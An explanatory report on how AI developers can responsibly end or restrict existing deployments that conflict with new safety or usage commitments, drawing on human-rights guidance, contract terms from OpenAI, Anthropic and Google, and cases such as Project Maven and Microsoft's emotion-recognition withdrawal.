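# How AI developers should wind down deployments that conflict with newly adopted commitments

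## What is the conflict, and what does responsible exit mean?

AI developers set rules for what customers may do with their models and how safe a model must be before anyone uses it, and they revise those rules often. A revised rule can conflict with an existing arrangement, such as a contract with two years left or a model that thousands of companies have built into their software. The developer then has to leave the arrangement alone, change it or end it. Writers on business and human rights use the term "responsible exit" for an ending that a company plans in order to limit both the harm of staying and the harm of leaving. They developed the idea for companies that pulled out of countries or dropped business partners, mostly without AI in mind.

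In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to its language model to a software company that processes medical documents. Insurers pay the company to handle medical claims, and for some of them the model refuses claims without human review. In March, the developer adopts a rule against this practice. The software company, which had complied with the developer's rules until then, is now in breach even though it has changed nothing. A hospital also uses the company's product to summarise patient records before ward rounds, and both services run on the same account. If the developer closes that account to stop the unreviewed refusals, the hospital loses its summaries.

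The March rule is a new commitment, meaning a safety or use rule that a developer adopts after a deployment has begun. The claims service and the record summaries are existing deployments, since they were already in use when the developer adopted the rule. The hospital is a dependent, meaning any person or organisation, customer or not, that would be worse off if the service stopped.

### Three kinds of conflict

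The claims case is a conflict over use, in which a customer does something with the model that a new use policy forbids. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a real policy change of this kind, a revision of 12 November 2026 in which Anthropic banned the use of its Claude models to build networks of fake websites that sway search results and AI answers. The same revision loosened other rules, dropping a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns and removing journalism from the list of high-risk uses. If the older rules allowed such networks, a marketing agency running one on 11 November would have been in breach the next day. The agency could end the breach itself by stopping the forbidden use, and it could keep using the model for other work.

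When the conflict is over the model itself, customers cannot resolve it by changing their behavior, because the fault lies in what the developer supplies. Suppose a developer decides that no model may stay in service if it gives real help with making biological weapons, and last year's model, which still runs in several thousand products, fails the test. Every customer is affected at once, including the hospital's supplier, even though none of them has misbehaved.

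A developer may also exclude a whole product or class of customer. It might decide to stop offering companion chatbots for children, or to stop working for police forces. Careful customers then lose access along with careless ones. Few public cases follow purely from a new safety commitment, but OpenAI's plan to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor looks similar from the customer's side. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November because of who now owned the tool, regardless of how people used it. The account doesn't link the decision to a safety rule, so Cursor is only an analogy.

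### Exit, suspension, restriction, retirement

Exit means ending a deployment or business relationship, wholly or in part. A suspension stops the service, but the service may resume later. A partial restriction removes certain users, features or uses while the rest continues. In the claims case, the developer could require a person to approve every refusal, or block only the claims traffic, without affecting the hospital's service. The wind-down is the managed period between the decision to exit and the end of service, and a partial restriction that applies only during this period is an interim restriction.

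These categories can overlap. In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian report about the storage of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The ministry's access was therefore only partly restricted, while the unit lost the disabled services entirely. Microsoft was enforcing terms that already prohibited mass surveillance, so the case involves no new commitment and is only an analogy here.

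Whether a decision counts as an exit depends less on what it is called than on what stops and who is affected. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible disengagement*, guidance from an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, counts a sharp fall in orders as disengagement because it can harm suppliers and workers about as much as full termination. By the same reasoning, cutting a customer's usage limit to a tenth can count as an exit, because it may end the customer's product even if the developer has not formally ended the service.

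Routine model retirement needs separate handling because the deployment doesn't conflict with a commitment. Developers withdraw old models because they cost too much to run or because newer ones do the job better, though people who depend on the old models may still suffer. The Ethical Trading Initiative draws a comparable line between commercial exits and exits that follow from due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people. One purchasing company told the initiative's interviewers that exits over human rights are harder, since a company can prepare for a planned business decision. The initiative still expects companies to consider the people affected, whatever the reason for leaving. Developers can therefore learn something from routine retirements about moving customers to another model, but little about how to weigh a continuing harm against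 a continuing service.

### Who stands where

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) sorts participants into data suppliers, developers of the underlying models, downstream developers who build products on them, deployers who offer those products to people, and individual users. One company can hold several of these positions, as OpenAI does. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

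The parties involved in an exit are slightly different. The developer makes the model and adopts the new commitment. A cloud reseller may sell access to the model as part of its own service, or an integrator may build the model into a client's systems, so the developer never deals with the final buyer. In the hypothetical case, the customer is the software company. End users, such as a claims handler at the insurer or a doctor on the ward, work with the product. Affected third parties never use it, and they include the policyholder whose claim the model refuses and the patient whose record it summarizes for the doctor.

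The further a harm is from the developer, the less the developer is likely to know about it. Technology vendors that rely on sales partners often do not fully know who buys their products or how those buyers use them, according to BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*. A developer that sells through a reseller may have no contract with the software company and may not know that the hospital exists. Developers that sell directly can also lack information. Microsoft's review, as Smith described it, relied on the company's own financial statements, documents and messages and did not access the customer's content. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

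### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard that is not legally binding, a company's responsibility depends on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship.

A company causes a harm when its own actions are enough to produce it. In BSR's example, a company designs and uses a biased AI recruiting tool that discriminates against minority applicants. Such a company should stop causing the harm. A company contributes to a harm when it enables or encourages someone else to do it, as when an app developer puts no safety filters on a chatbot and users create child sexual abuse material with it. That company should end its contribution and use its leverage (its ability to change a business partner's harmful conduct) to reduce any remaining harm.

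A company is directly linked to a harm when it neither caused nor contributed to it, but the harm is connected to its products through a customer or other partner. Microsoft's Israeli case plausibly belongs here, since another party carried out the alleged surveillance and Microsoft's standard terms forbade it. Smith's statement does not use the term "directly linked", so this classification is an inference. Someone who thinks Microsoft should have foreseen the problem would say it contributed.

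Under Principle 22, companies that cause or contribute to a harm should provide remedy or cooperate in it, while a company that is only directly linked need not. BSR treats these categories as a spectrum, and a company's place on it often depends on how foreseeable the harm was and how good its safeguards were. A company with adequate safeguards is more likely to count as only directly linked, and so to have no duty to provide remedy. BSR's members have an obvious interest in that reading, though it is reasonable.

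A developer that bans unreviewed refusals of medical claims has put in writing that it foresees the harm. If it then lets the software company continue those refusals for another year, it can no longer say the harm was unforeseen, and its involvement has moved some way from "directly linked" towards "contributing". A developer that keeps a model in service after the model fails the developer's own safety standard is in a worse position still, because the defect is in its own product.

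### The factors in Principle 19

Principle 19 itself names only two things that determine the appropriate action: the kind of involvement, and the extent of the company's leverage. The better-known list is in the official commentary, and it applies to companies that are directly linked to a harm. The United Nations text there names four factors:

- the company's leverage over its partner
- how crucial the relationship is to the company
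- the severity of the abuse
- whether ending the relationship would itself harm human rights

The list is open-ended, and its items are not weighted. It also does not give a company that causes or contributes to harm a reason to continue, because under the commentary such a company should stop.

In the claims case, the developer's leverage is mainly its power to withhold the model. Whether to stay and use that power or to leave depends heavily on how easily the software company could buy a substitute. Severity covers how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Delaying a cancer drug can be more severe than delaying payment for a wheelchair, because the insurer can still pay for the wheelchair later, while the drug may no longer help. The harm of ending the relationship includes the effects on the hospital's wards but not the developer's lost revenue, because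 this factor concerns human rights consequences.

The term "crucial" fits AI developers awkwardly. The commentary suggests that a relationship is crucial if it provides a product or service essential to the company's business, with no reasonable alternative source. A manufacturer's relationship with the only supplier of some component fits that description. A developer's customer mostly provides money, which other customers also provide. How crucial the developer is to the customer is a sensible question too, but the commentary does not include it under this heading, and the answer belongs with the harm of ending the relationship. A developer that stays because it calls its largest contract crucial is stretching the definition. Even when a relationship is crucial, the company has limited time. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether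 to leave.

A company that lacks leverage and cannot gain any should consider ending the relationship, after credibly assessing the harm this would do. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the abuse, and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences. The hospital's benefit does not offset the refused claims. BSR reads the Guiding Principles as ruling out such offsetting, and recommends the least intrusive measure that still achieves the purpose. In the hypothetical case, that probably means separating the two services before closing anything.

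### What makes an exit responsible

Responsible exit has no single official definition. B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, makes this point about the United Nations in *Redefining ‘Responsible Exit’ in the Context of the Crime of Aggression*. The UN human rights office leaves the meaning implicit in the Guiding Principles. Under that meaning, a company concludes through due diligence that it cannot stay and still respect human rights, then manages its departure to reduce the harm that leaving causes. The Ethical Trading Initiative defines responsible disengagement as partial or full withdrawal that identifies, prevents and mitigates effects on the rights of people in the supply chain. B4Ukraine adds that the exit should be time-bound and put immediate harm reduction first.

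The definitions require a company to examine the harm of both staying and leaving, but they emphasize different mistakes. The Ethical Trading Initiative is concerned about workers who lose their jobs when a buyer leaves, and treats exit as a last resort. B4Ukraine focuses on companies that never leave. Many multinationals that remained in Russia after 2022 cited the harm that leaving would do, but the coalition found that most had not done the due diligence to support the claim. An AI developer could likewise cite harm to a hospital as a reason to continue a deployment, without having assessed that harm. Conversely, OHCHR's *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), a note from the UN human rights office, observes that an exit under public pressure may improve a company's reputation without improving anything for people on the ground.

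### Where the borrowed literature fits badly

There is little guidance for AI developers on leaving a customer. Of the seven recommendations for foundation model developers in BSR's summary, the closest is to make informed choices about model access and availability. This report therefore borrows mostly from two kinds of source. The Ethical Trading Initiative wrote guidance for buyers leaving suppliers, and the International Chamber of Commerce drafted guidance for companies deciding whether to remain in countries in crisis or conflict (ICC, 2024). The much-studied departures, such as the telecoms company Telenor's from Myanmar, were also from countries in crisis or conflict.

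A developer that ends a deployment is a supplier leaving a customer, so the people harmed are those who lose a service, and the developer may never have heard of them. A clothing brand that drops a factory, by contrast, knows roughly where to find the workers who lose income. Finance is a closer comparison because banks and investors supply something to their clients. UNEP Finance Initiative's *Responsible exit considerations* asks them to check whether risks to people would grow once they leave and lose their leverage, and to set tighter deadlines for correcting more severe harms. Both ideas apply well to AI developers, but a product may stop working the day its model disappears, whereas a company keeps running after a shareholder sells.

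The cause of the exit also differs, because the developer has changed its own rule, whereas in most of this literature the company reacts to an event such as a war, a coup or an audit that finds forced labour. The closest precedent in the Ethical Trading Initiative guidance is a tuna case in which a group of seafood buyers reviewed their purchasing policies together and committed to stop buying fish caught by long-line methods, because of the association with forced labour. This new commitment excluded a whole class of supplier, and the buyers justified it by saying they could not effectively reduce the risk one supplier at a time. That fits one of the three situations in which, according to the guidance, the OECD guidelines for multinational companies accept disengagement: attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the harm is too severe, or reducing it is not feasible. A developer that excludes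 a class of customer without first trying to change their conduct would need to argue that the harm is too severe or that reducing it is not feasible.

One expectation in the Guiding Principles applies readily to AI developers. Under the commentary to Principle 18, a company should assess its effects on people before decisions such as entering a market, launching a product or changing a policy. A developer that did so would have learnt about the hospital in February, or at least asked the software company who else was using the account.

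## Can a developer lawfully end or change an existing deal?

A developer can usually stop within a month or two if the customer bought access on standard online terms. If the customer signed an order for several years, the developer may have to wait or pay damages. It has the least freedom to stop under US government contracts. The answer depends on a few clauses, starting with the one that makes the usage policy part of the contract.

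### How a usage policy binds a customer

In the claims case, the March rule begins as a page on the developer's website, with no legal force of its own. It becomes binding because the customer's agreement incorporates the developer's policies by reference, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of contract. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains that vendors like this arrangement because they can change a policy alone, while changing the contract requires both sides' consent. The arrangement applies to customers who accept standard terms on a web page, but often not to customers who sign an order.

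Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement, for example, OpenAI may update its policies by posting the change online, and it gives at least 30 days' notice if it judges that the change materially affects the customer. A customer who keeps using the service accepts the update. However, an update does not apply to an order form that both sides signed before the update was announced, unless the law requires the change. The March rule would therefore bind a software company that had agreed to the terms on a web page, but not one that had signed a two-year order in October.

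Specially negotiated wording is stronger still. Under the same agreement, an order form takes precedence over every other document, including the usage policy. A line in the order form permitting automated refusals would therefore override a usage policy that forbids them. Service-specific terms come next and prevail over the main agreement, as OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also state.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, gave customers less protection. They incorporated the usage policy, allowed Anthropic to update it and made no exception for signed orders. Changes to the terms took effect 30 days after posting and did not apply retroactively, so customers were protected for what they had already done but not for what they planned to do. Anthropic gave about the same notice for its *Usage policy update* (2025), which appeared on 15 August and took effect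 on 15 September.

### Suspension, termination and refunds

OpenAI's agreement does not let the company leave early without cause. It can terminate if the customer fails to correct a material breach within 30 days, becomes insolvent, or closes. Otherwise, to end the deal, OpenAI has to let the term run out and decline to renew, with 30 days' notice. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and immediately if it reasonably believed the law prohibited the service. ConductAtlas archives companies' terms, and its *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination* describes the same rights in Anthropic's commercial terms and counts similar clauses on 267 of 352 platforms.

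Google's cloud terms (2026) require at least 12 months' notice before the company discontinues a service, subject to an exception, unless it provides a materially similar replacement. A safer model that did the same work as an unsafe one might count as such a replacement, in which case Google would not have to give the 12 months' notice.

Suspension is quicker, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to suspend a customer that violates their policies. OpenAI can also suspend service in a "Security Emergency", which covers any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm to a third party. It must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to suspend all or part of the service and disclaimed liability for the customer's losses. According to ConductAtlas (2026), in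 September 2026 Google widened its grounds for suspending cloud customers it considers a financial or behavioural risk.

Customers have little claim to a refund. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and ConductAtlas quotes the same wording from the January 2026 version. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also let the company suspend or cancel a prepaid balance when it suspends or ends the service. Anthropic's 2024 terms had no refund clause for customers whose service Anthropic ended.

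### The March rule under three contracts

Suppose first that the software company buys API access (a connection through which its product calls the model) on a monthly term. Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, the developer could end the contract with 30 days' notice, without needing a reason. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer would announce the rule, wait 30 days and then suspend the company if the unreviewed refusals continued. To close the whole account, it would decline to renew, which takes one to two months depending on when in the month it gives notice. The developer would owe no damages in either case. Stopping on the day of the announcement is harder to justify because the new rule does not yet apply, so the developer would need to rely on the law or on the risk of harm.

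Suppose the company signed a two-year order on OpenAI's wording, starting on 1 October. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a similarly long contract, a three-year deal that reportedly includes a revenue commitment from ServiceNow. The March rule does not apply to the two-year order, so if the developer closes the account on 1 April, it breaches the contract with 18 months left to run.

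Damages for breach are normally meant to put the customer in the position it would be in if the contract had been performed. Say the company paid $100,000 a month, the nearest substitute costs $130,000, and moving to it costs $200,000 in engineering work. The extra fees come to $540,000 over 18 months, and the total is $740,000 if the arbitrator counts the move as a direct loss. OpenAI's agreement caps liability at what the customer paid in the preceding 12 months, which here is six payments, or $600,000. It also excludes lost profits, so the company could not recover what it would have earned from an insurer that left.

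Neither limit applies to wilful misconduct, and a customer would argue that a deliberate closure qualifies. That argument could fail, since choosing to break a contract is not always misconduct. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that the state's ban on contracting out of liability for wilful injury does not apply to a pure breach of contract. But the court was interpreting a statute, not OpenAI's wording, so a developer should budget for more than the cap.

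A better option for the developer is to use the Security Emergency clause to suspend only the claims traffic, on the ground that unreviewed refusals create a credible risk of harm to patients. The hospital's summaries could keep running. The software company would reply that the developer knew about this use in October and didn't object. Evidence that patients were wrongly refused treatment would be a much stronger response than the new policy.

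If the fault is in the model, OpenAI's agreement is more permissive, allowing the company to update its services even when this materially reduces what they can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice. Any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminates "for cause", a phrase the agreement does not define. A customer that leaves because an update removed a function it paid for could therefore still owe the rest of its commitment.

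The third customer is a US federal agency that uses the model to decide benefit claims. On 30 April 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved contract terms for OpenAI that require both parties to sign any material change to the agreement. The terms also require the government's consent to any material reduction in the service, so withdrawing an unsafe model may need consent too. The government's version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly prevents a revised usage policy from applying during the current order unless the agency buys additional services.

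Both companies must keep performing during a dispute, even if they believe the agency has broken the agreement. If one stops, the agency could buy a substitute and claim the extra cost. OpenAI's federal terms do let it suspend service for as long as reasonably necessary to prevent a credible risk of harm. Anthropic's right to suspend service temporarily covers only risks to the service itself or attacks on it, which does not obviously include an agency refusing benefits to people entitled to them. OpenAI's terms are also more financially favorable to the agency, with a pro rata refund if the company discontinues a service.

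These freezes mainly protect customers that keep using the services they first bought. An earlier federal contract with OpenAI fixed the policies at the date of signing but treated the use of new services as agreement to updated policies. Both companies' current terms contain similar exceptions. Developers release new models every few months, and a customer that adopts one may become subject to the updated policy.

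### Laws that restrict or excuse an abrupt exit

Consumers have protections that a developer cannot remove by contract. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, courts may strike down clauses that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds, or change terms without a valid reason stated in the contract. Preventing grave harm would probably count as a serious ground, but a change of commercial strategy probably would not. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content lets consumers cancel free of charge if a change makes a continuing service more than slightly worse. These rules would help a subscriber to a companion chatbot, but not the software company.

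Business customers in the EU might rely on the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch provider. The definition covers on-demand access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources but does not name model APIs. A hosted model fits it fairly well, since the customer rents a share of the developer's computing capacity and the Act is meant to cover software delivered as a service. A developer could argue that its customers buy only a model's output and have no computing resources to configure. The reading that includes hosted models seems more likely to prevail, but the question is not settled.

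Even on that reading, the Act does little to keep a service running. The customer starts the process, with a notice period of no more than two months. The provider must then maintain the service during a transition that normally lasts up to 30 days, after which the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. None of this stops a developer from declining to renew, and the customer can take its data but not the model. The Act separately presumes that a clause imposed on another business is unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. That protection covers only terms about data and data-related obligations, so it may not apply to an ordinary API contract.

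The law can also release a developer from its promise. California law, which governs the standard OpenAI and Anthropic agreements for most customers, excuses a party from performing when the operation of law prevents it, even if the parties agreed otherwise. A developer's own commitment is not law, and it does not qualify under OpenAI's force majeure clause, which excuses failures caused by events outside a party's reasonable control. A government order does qualify. Anthropic reported receiving one from the US government, an export control directive to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. New legislation can have the same effect, unless it exempts systems already in use, as parts of the EU AI Act do.

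If the customer's conduct is illegal, the developer does not need a new policy to act. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary on a health insurer's behalf. OpenAI's agreement already forbids illegal uses. For claims from California, the developer could have acted before March.

### "We are bound by contract"

A developer that keeps the claims service running for another 18 months may say that its contract requires this, which is often only partly true. Anyone given this defence should ask which clause prevents the developer from suspending only the refusals, and how much breaking that clause would cost. The developer may easily be able to afford it. The defence is also weak if the developer signed or renewed the order while drafting the rule, because it then knowingly created the conflict.

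Where the contract does prevent the developer from ending or changing the deal, the developer also has a moral reason to keep its promise. The software company followed every rule the developer gave it, and may have turned down other suppliers because it expected two years of service. A developer that breaks such promises whenever its views change gives people a reason to doubt its safety commitments, which are also promises. And because few companies supply the most capable models, an unlimited right to cut off customers would give those companies a large say over how other people run their businesses.

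The software company and the developer cannot sign away other people's interests. A policyholder whose cancer drug the model refuses never agreed to the order. OpenAI's agreement expressly denies third parties any rights under it, so policyholders could not enforce even a term in their favour. It would be strange to make them bear the harm from a bargain that deliberately excludes them. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that keeping a promise is one duty among several, and that a more pressing duty can outweigh it. On this view, whether the developer can wait for the order to expire depends largely on how severe the harm is. It can wait to apply a new rule about labelling AI-written text, but it must stop refusals of cancer treatment before then.

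The developer can then break the contract and pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), described the legal duty to keep a contract as no more than a prediction that whoever breaks it will owe damages. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), objects that a legal system content with payment falls short of what promising morally requires. Her objection is strongest against a seller who breaks a contract because another buyer has offered more, and much weaker against a developer that gives up revenue and pays compensation to protect patients.

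Damages still go only to the software company, because the hospital has no contract with the developer and no claim against it. The liability cap may also cover less than the company's losses, and relying on it looks ungenerous when the developer was the one that changed its mind. But it would be perverse to compensate the company for profits it hoped to make from unreviewed refusals. The developer would do better to offer more than the cap for the cost of moving legitimate services, and nothing for those lost profits.

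### Writing the exit into the contract

Most of these difficulties are easier to avoid when signing a contract than to resolve later. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of its standard agreement, let the company terminate any order to prevent a credible risk of harm. The 2025 agreement allows only suspension on that ground. The change gave customers more security, but it leaves a developer with only a temporary remedy when it concludes that a use is permanently unacceptable.

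A better policy-change clause would apply new rules to signed orders after a fixed period, but only if the rules address severe harm. The customer could leave, get a refund of unused fees and be released from any remaining minimum commitment. Many customers would ask for a lower price in return, or for an outside expert to confirm that the harm is severe. Those requests are reasonable, because an unrestricted clause would let the developer rewrite the deal whenever it liked.

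The contract should also let the developer suspend one use without disrupting the others. Anthropic's 2024 terms already permitted suspension of "any portion" of the service, but that right is of little use if the developer cannot tell the portions apart, as when the claims service and the ward summaries share an account. Requiring a separate account or access key for each high-risk use would let the developer distinguish them.

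A developer and customer can agree on transition help most easily before either wants to end the deal. Under Anthropic's federal terms, if the company removes a country from its supported list, an agency using the service there has six months to move, unless the law forbids it. A similar clause for new safety rules could keep permitted uses running for a stated time, give the customer early access to a replacement model for testing, and set out who pays for the move. The period would have to be shorter for uses that are causing harm.

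Finally, the terms need to reach the vendor's own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a flow-down clause, which passes the developer's conditions on to the vendor's buyers. The clause, found in three software agreements, binds those buyers to the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. A clause fixed to the version at signing would leave them under the old rules. But if the vendor's own order freezes the policy, a clause tied to the current version can bind an insurer to a ban on unreviewed refusals that does not yet apply to the software company selling it the tool. The vendor's contracts therefore need the same rule on updates as the developer's contract with the vendor, and a duty to forward any notice of a change within a few days.

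## Should existing customers be exempt from the new commitment?

A developer that has the right to change a deal still has to decide whether to do so. Suppose the developer in the claims case can lawfully apply the March rule to the software company, or can afford the damages for doing so. The software company will still argue that it signed under the old rules and should get to keep them. Regulators use the term grandfathering for exempting existing deployments from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. An exemption of a few months is often reasonable, and a minor rule can justify a longer one. Grandfathering is hard to defend when a deployment is seriously hurting people who never agreed to the deal.

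### Five options

In the claims case, the developer could choose any of the following:

- A permanent exemption lets the software company keep refusing claims without review for as long as it remains a customer.
- An exemption until the contract ends lets it continue until its two-year order expires, and the new rule covers any renewal.
- A fixed transition gives every existing customer the same deadline, such as 30 June, whatever its contract provides.
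- With no exemption, the rule applies to old and new customers from the same day.
- The developer can also narrow or drop the commitment, so that the claims service no longer breaches it.

In 2023, the companion-chatbot app Replika restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before it removed the feature, which was close to a permanent exemption. Larger developers have tried the other four options, with mixed results.

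### Why exempt anyone?

The best reason for an exemption is that existing customers relied on the old rules. The software company designed its product around refusals that nobody reviews, and it quoted insurers a price too low to cover reviewers' wages. How much this matters depends on how long the company had reason to expect stability. Under standard online terms, that was about a month. If it negotiated a two-year freeze, it could expect two years, and it probably paid for the freeze.

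Some losses are also foreseeable. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not protect people from losses caused by new laws, because people who expect protection have less reason to anticipate change. A vendor that automates refusals of medical care could have expected objections, particularly after California restricted the practice in January 2025. But Kaplow was writing about governments. A developer took the customer's money under the old rule and wrote the new one itself, so it has more reason than a government to share the customer's losses.

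Even when a customer has relied heavily on a deployment, that is at least as good a reason to compensate the customer as to continue the deployment. The developer could pay to rebuild the product so that a clinician checks each refusal. The software company would be little worse off, and patients would not have to wait for its order to expire. An exemption would cost the developer less, mainly because patients would bear the burden instead.

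The March rule governs only later refusals, so it is not retroactive, although customers also complain that a rule change in the middle of a contract is. It would be retroactive if the developer punished the company in April for refusals it made in February. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), counted retroactive laws among the ways a legal system can fail, but he also thought the law could never change if everyone who had relied on a rule were safe from changes to it. Fairness does require giving the company time to hire clinicians, but a transition of weeks or months is enough.

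Finally, exemptions make good rules easier to adopt. If every new rule forces a developer to break contracts, the developer will adopt fewer rules, or write them so loosely that no current customer is in breach. Suppose the developer needs a year to negotiate a claims rule that covers everyone, but could apply one to new customers tomorrow. The partial rule prevents far more harm than waiting if the developer has one claims service now and expects ten more within the year, but it does very little if ten are already running and only one more is expected. A rule that exempts every paying customer also costs the developer almost nothing, so it gives outsiders little evidence of how seriously the developer takes the harm.

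### What exemptions do to everyone else

A wrongful refusal harms a patient just as much whether the insurer bought the claims service in October, before the commitment, or in April, after it. Supporters of exemption can fairly reply that complying is harder for the October customer, who has a product to rebuild, than for the April customer, who has built nothing yet. That justifies a delay for as long as the rebuilding takes, but not a permanent exemption, because the two customers are in the same position afterward.

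Exempt customers also gain an advantage over their competitors. Suppose a claims service refuses 5,000 claims a month and a clinician's review of each refusal costs $15. A vendor that signs in April has to pay $75,000 a month for reviews that an exempt vendor can skip, so the exempt vendor can charge less and win the insurers that least want human review. The forbidden use could then grow, even though the developer adopted the rule to stop it. The developer can prevent some of this by capping exempt traffic at its March level and ending the exemption if another company buys the vendor. A short exemption also helps, because a vendor can't build much of a business on a few months of lower costs.

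If the developer says in January that anyone who signs before March can keep the old rule, buyers have two months to sign the longest orders they can get. The developer can limit this by closing the exemption on the day of the announcement and treating renewals and expansions as new business. Sales staff may still tip off favoured customers beforehand, so someone outside the sales team should check the orders signed in the weeks before the announcement.

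### Waiting out the contract: Project Maven

In September 2017, Google agreed to supply AI to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that identified objects in drone footage. Google told employees the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives saw the potential for $250 million a year, The Intercept (2019) reported. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By April 2018, Google Cloud's head, Diane Greene, had told staff she was sorry the company had signed before it had ethical guidelines, Fortune (2018) reported, citing Defense One.

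On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the 18-month contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The same day, in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) answered the calls for cancellation by stating that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" but would not pursue follow-on work. Maven therefore had about nine months left when Google adopted the new commitment.

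Google never conceded that Maven breached the principles. It had described the work as non-offensive, and Greene wrote that Google would fulfil the contract in a way consistent with the principles. But if the work was consistent with them, they gave Google no reason to refuse more of it, and if it wasn't, Google broke its own rule for nine months to keep a promise. Google may simply have concluded that the project was doing too much damage to its employees' trust. It was stricter about new business. That October, it passed on a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion, citing the principles, according to *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018).

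The contract's expiry did not fully separate Google from Maven. Shortly before the contract ended, Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this, according to an email obtained by The Intercept. Google evidently considered renting out computing power different enough from supplying image recognition to allow it. That may be right, but a developer that waits for a contract to expire should decide, and preferably announce, which of its other services the successor may use.

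Waiting was also easier for Google because the contract was short. If Google had signed a five-year contract, honouring it would have meant continuing until September 2022, more than four years after the principles appeared.

### A fixed deadline: Microsoft's emotion recognition

Microsoft used to sell software that guessed a person's emotional state, age and gender from a photograph of their face. In 2022, it decided to withdraw these features from general use. It said that there was no consensus on how to define emotions and that the link between expression and feeling varied across regions, groups and situations. Customers could also use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. New customers could no longer get access from 21 June 2022, while existing customers could keep using the features until 30 June 2023.

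The same announcement treated facial recognition, which identifies people, differently. New customers needed Microsoft's approval from that day, so nobody could rush to sign up under the old rule. Existing customers had a year to apply and would lose access if Microsoft had not approved their use by the deadline. Their transition therefore led to a review of what they were doing instead of an automatic shutdown. A developer could do the same in the claims case by asking each existing vendor to show by a certain date that a clinician reviews its refusals.

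Microsoft also kept the withdrawn features for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This exemption depends on what the technology is used for, not when the customer signed. It is easier to defend than one based on signing dates, because a tool that describes a smile to its blind user is much less likely to lead to someone losing a job.

The year Microsoft gave its other existing customers looks generous. The people whose faces these customers analysed had no contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft had warned that they might be unfairly denied services. A job applicant whom the software misread in May 2023 would have gained nothing from its closure to new customers eleven months earlier. Microsoft could have banned hiring and similar uses immediately and still given a photo-sorting app a year. It did not explain in its announcement why a year was necessary.

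### No exemption: Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to sell its Claude models in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such owners. Anthropic argued that governments could compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude to develop their own models and compete with American companies, so its motives were partly commercial.

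*Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the rule would take effect immediately. *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (Semafor, 2025) reported that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's announcement mentions no transition period or refund for existing customers.

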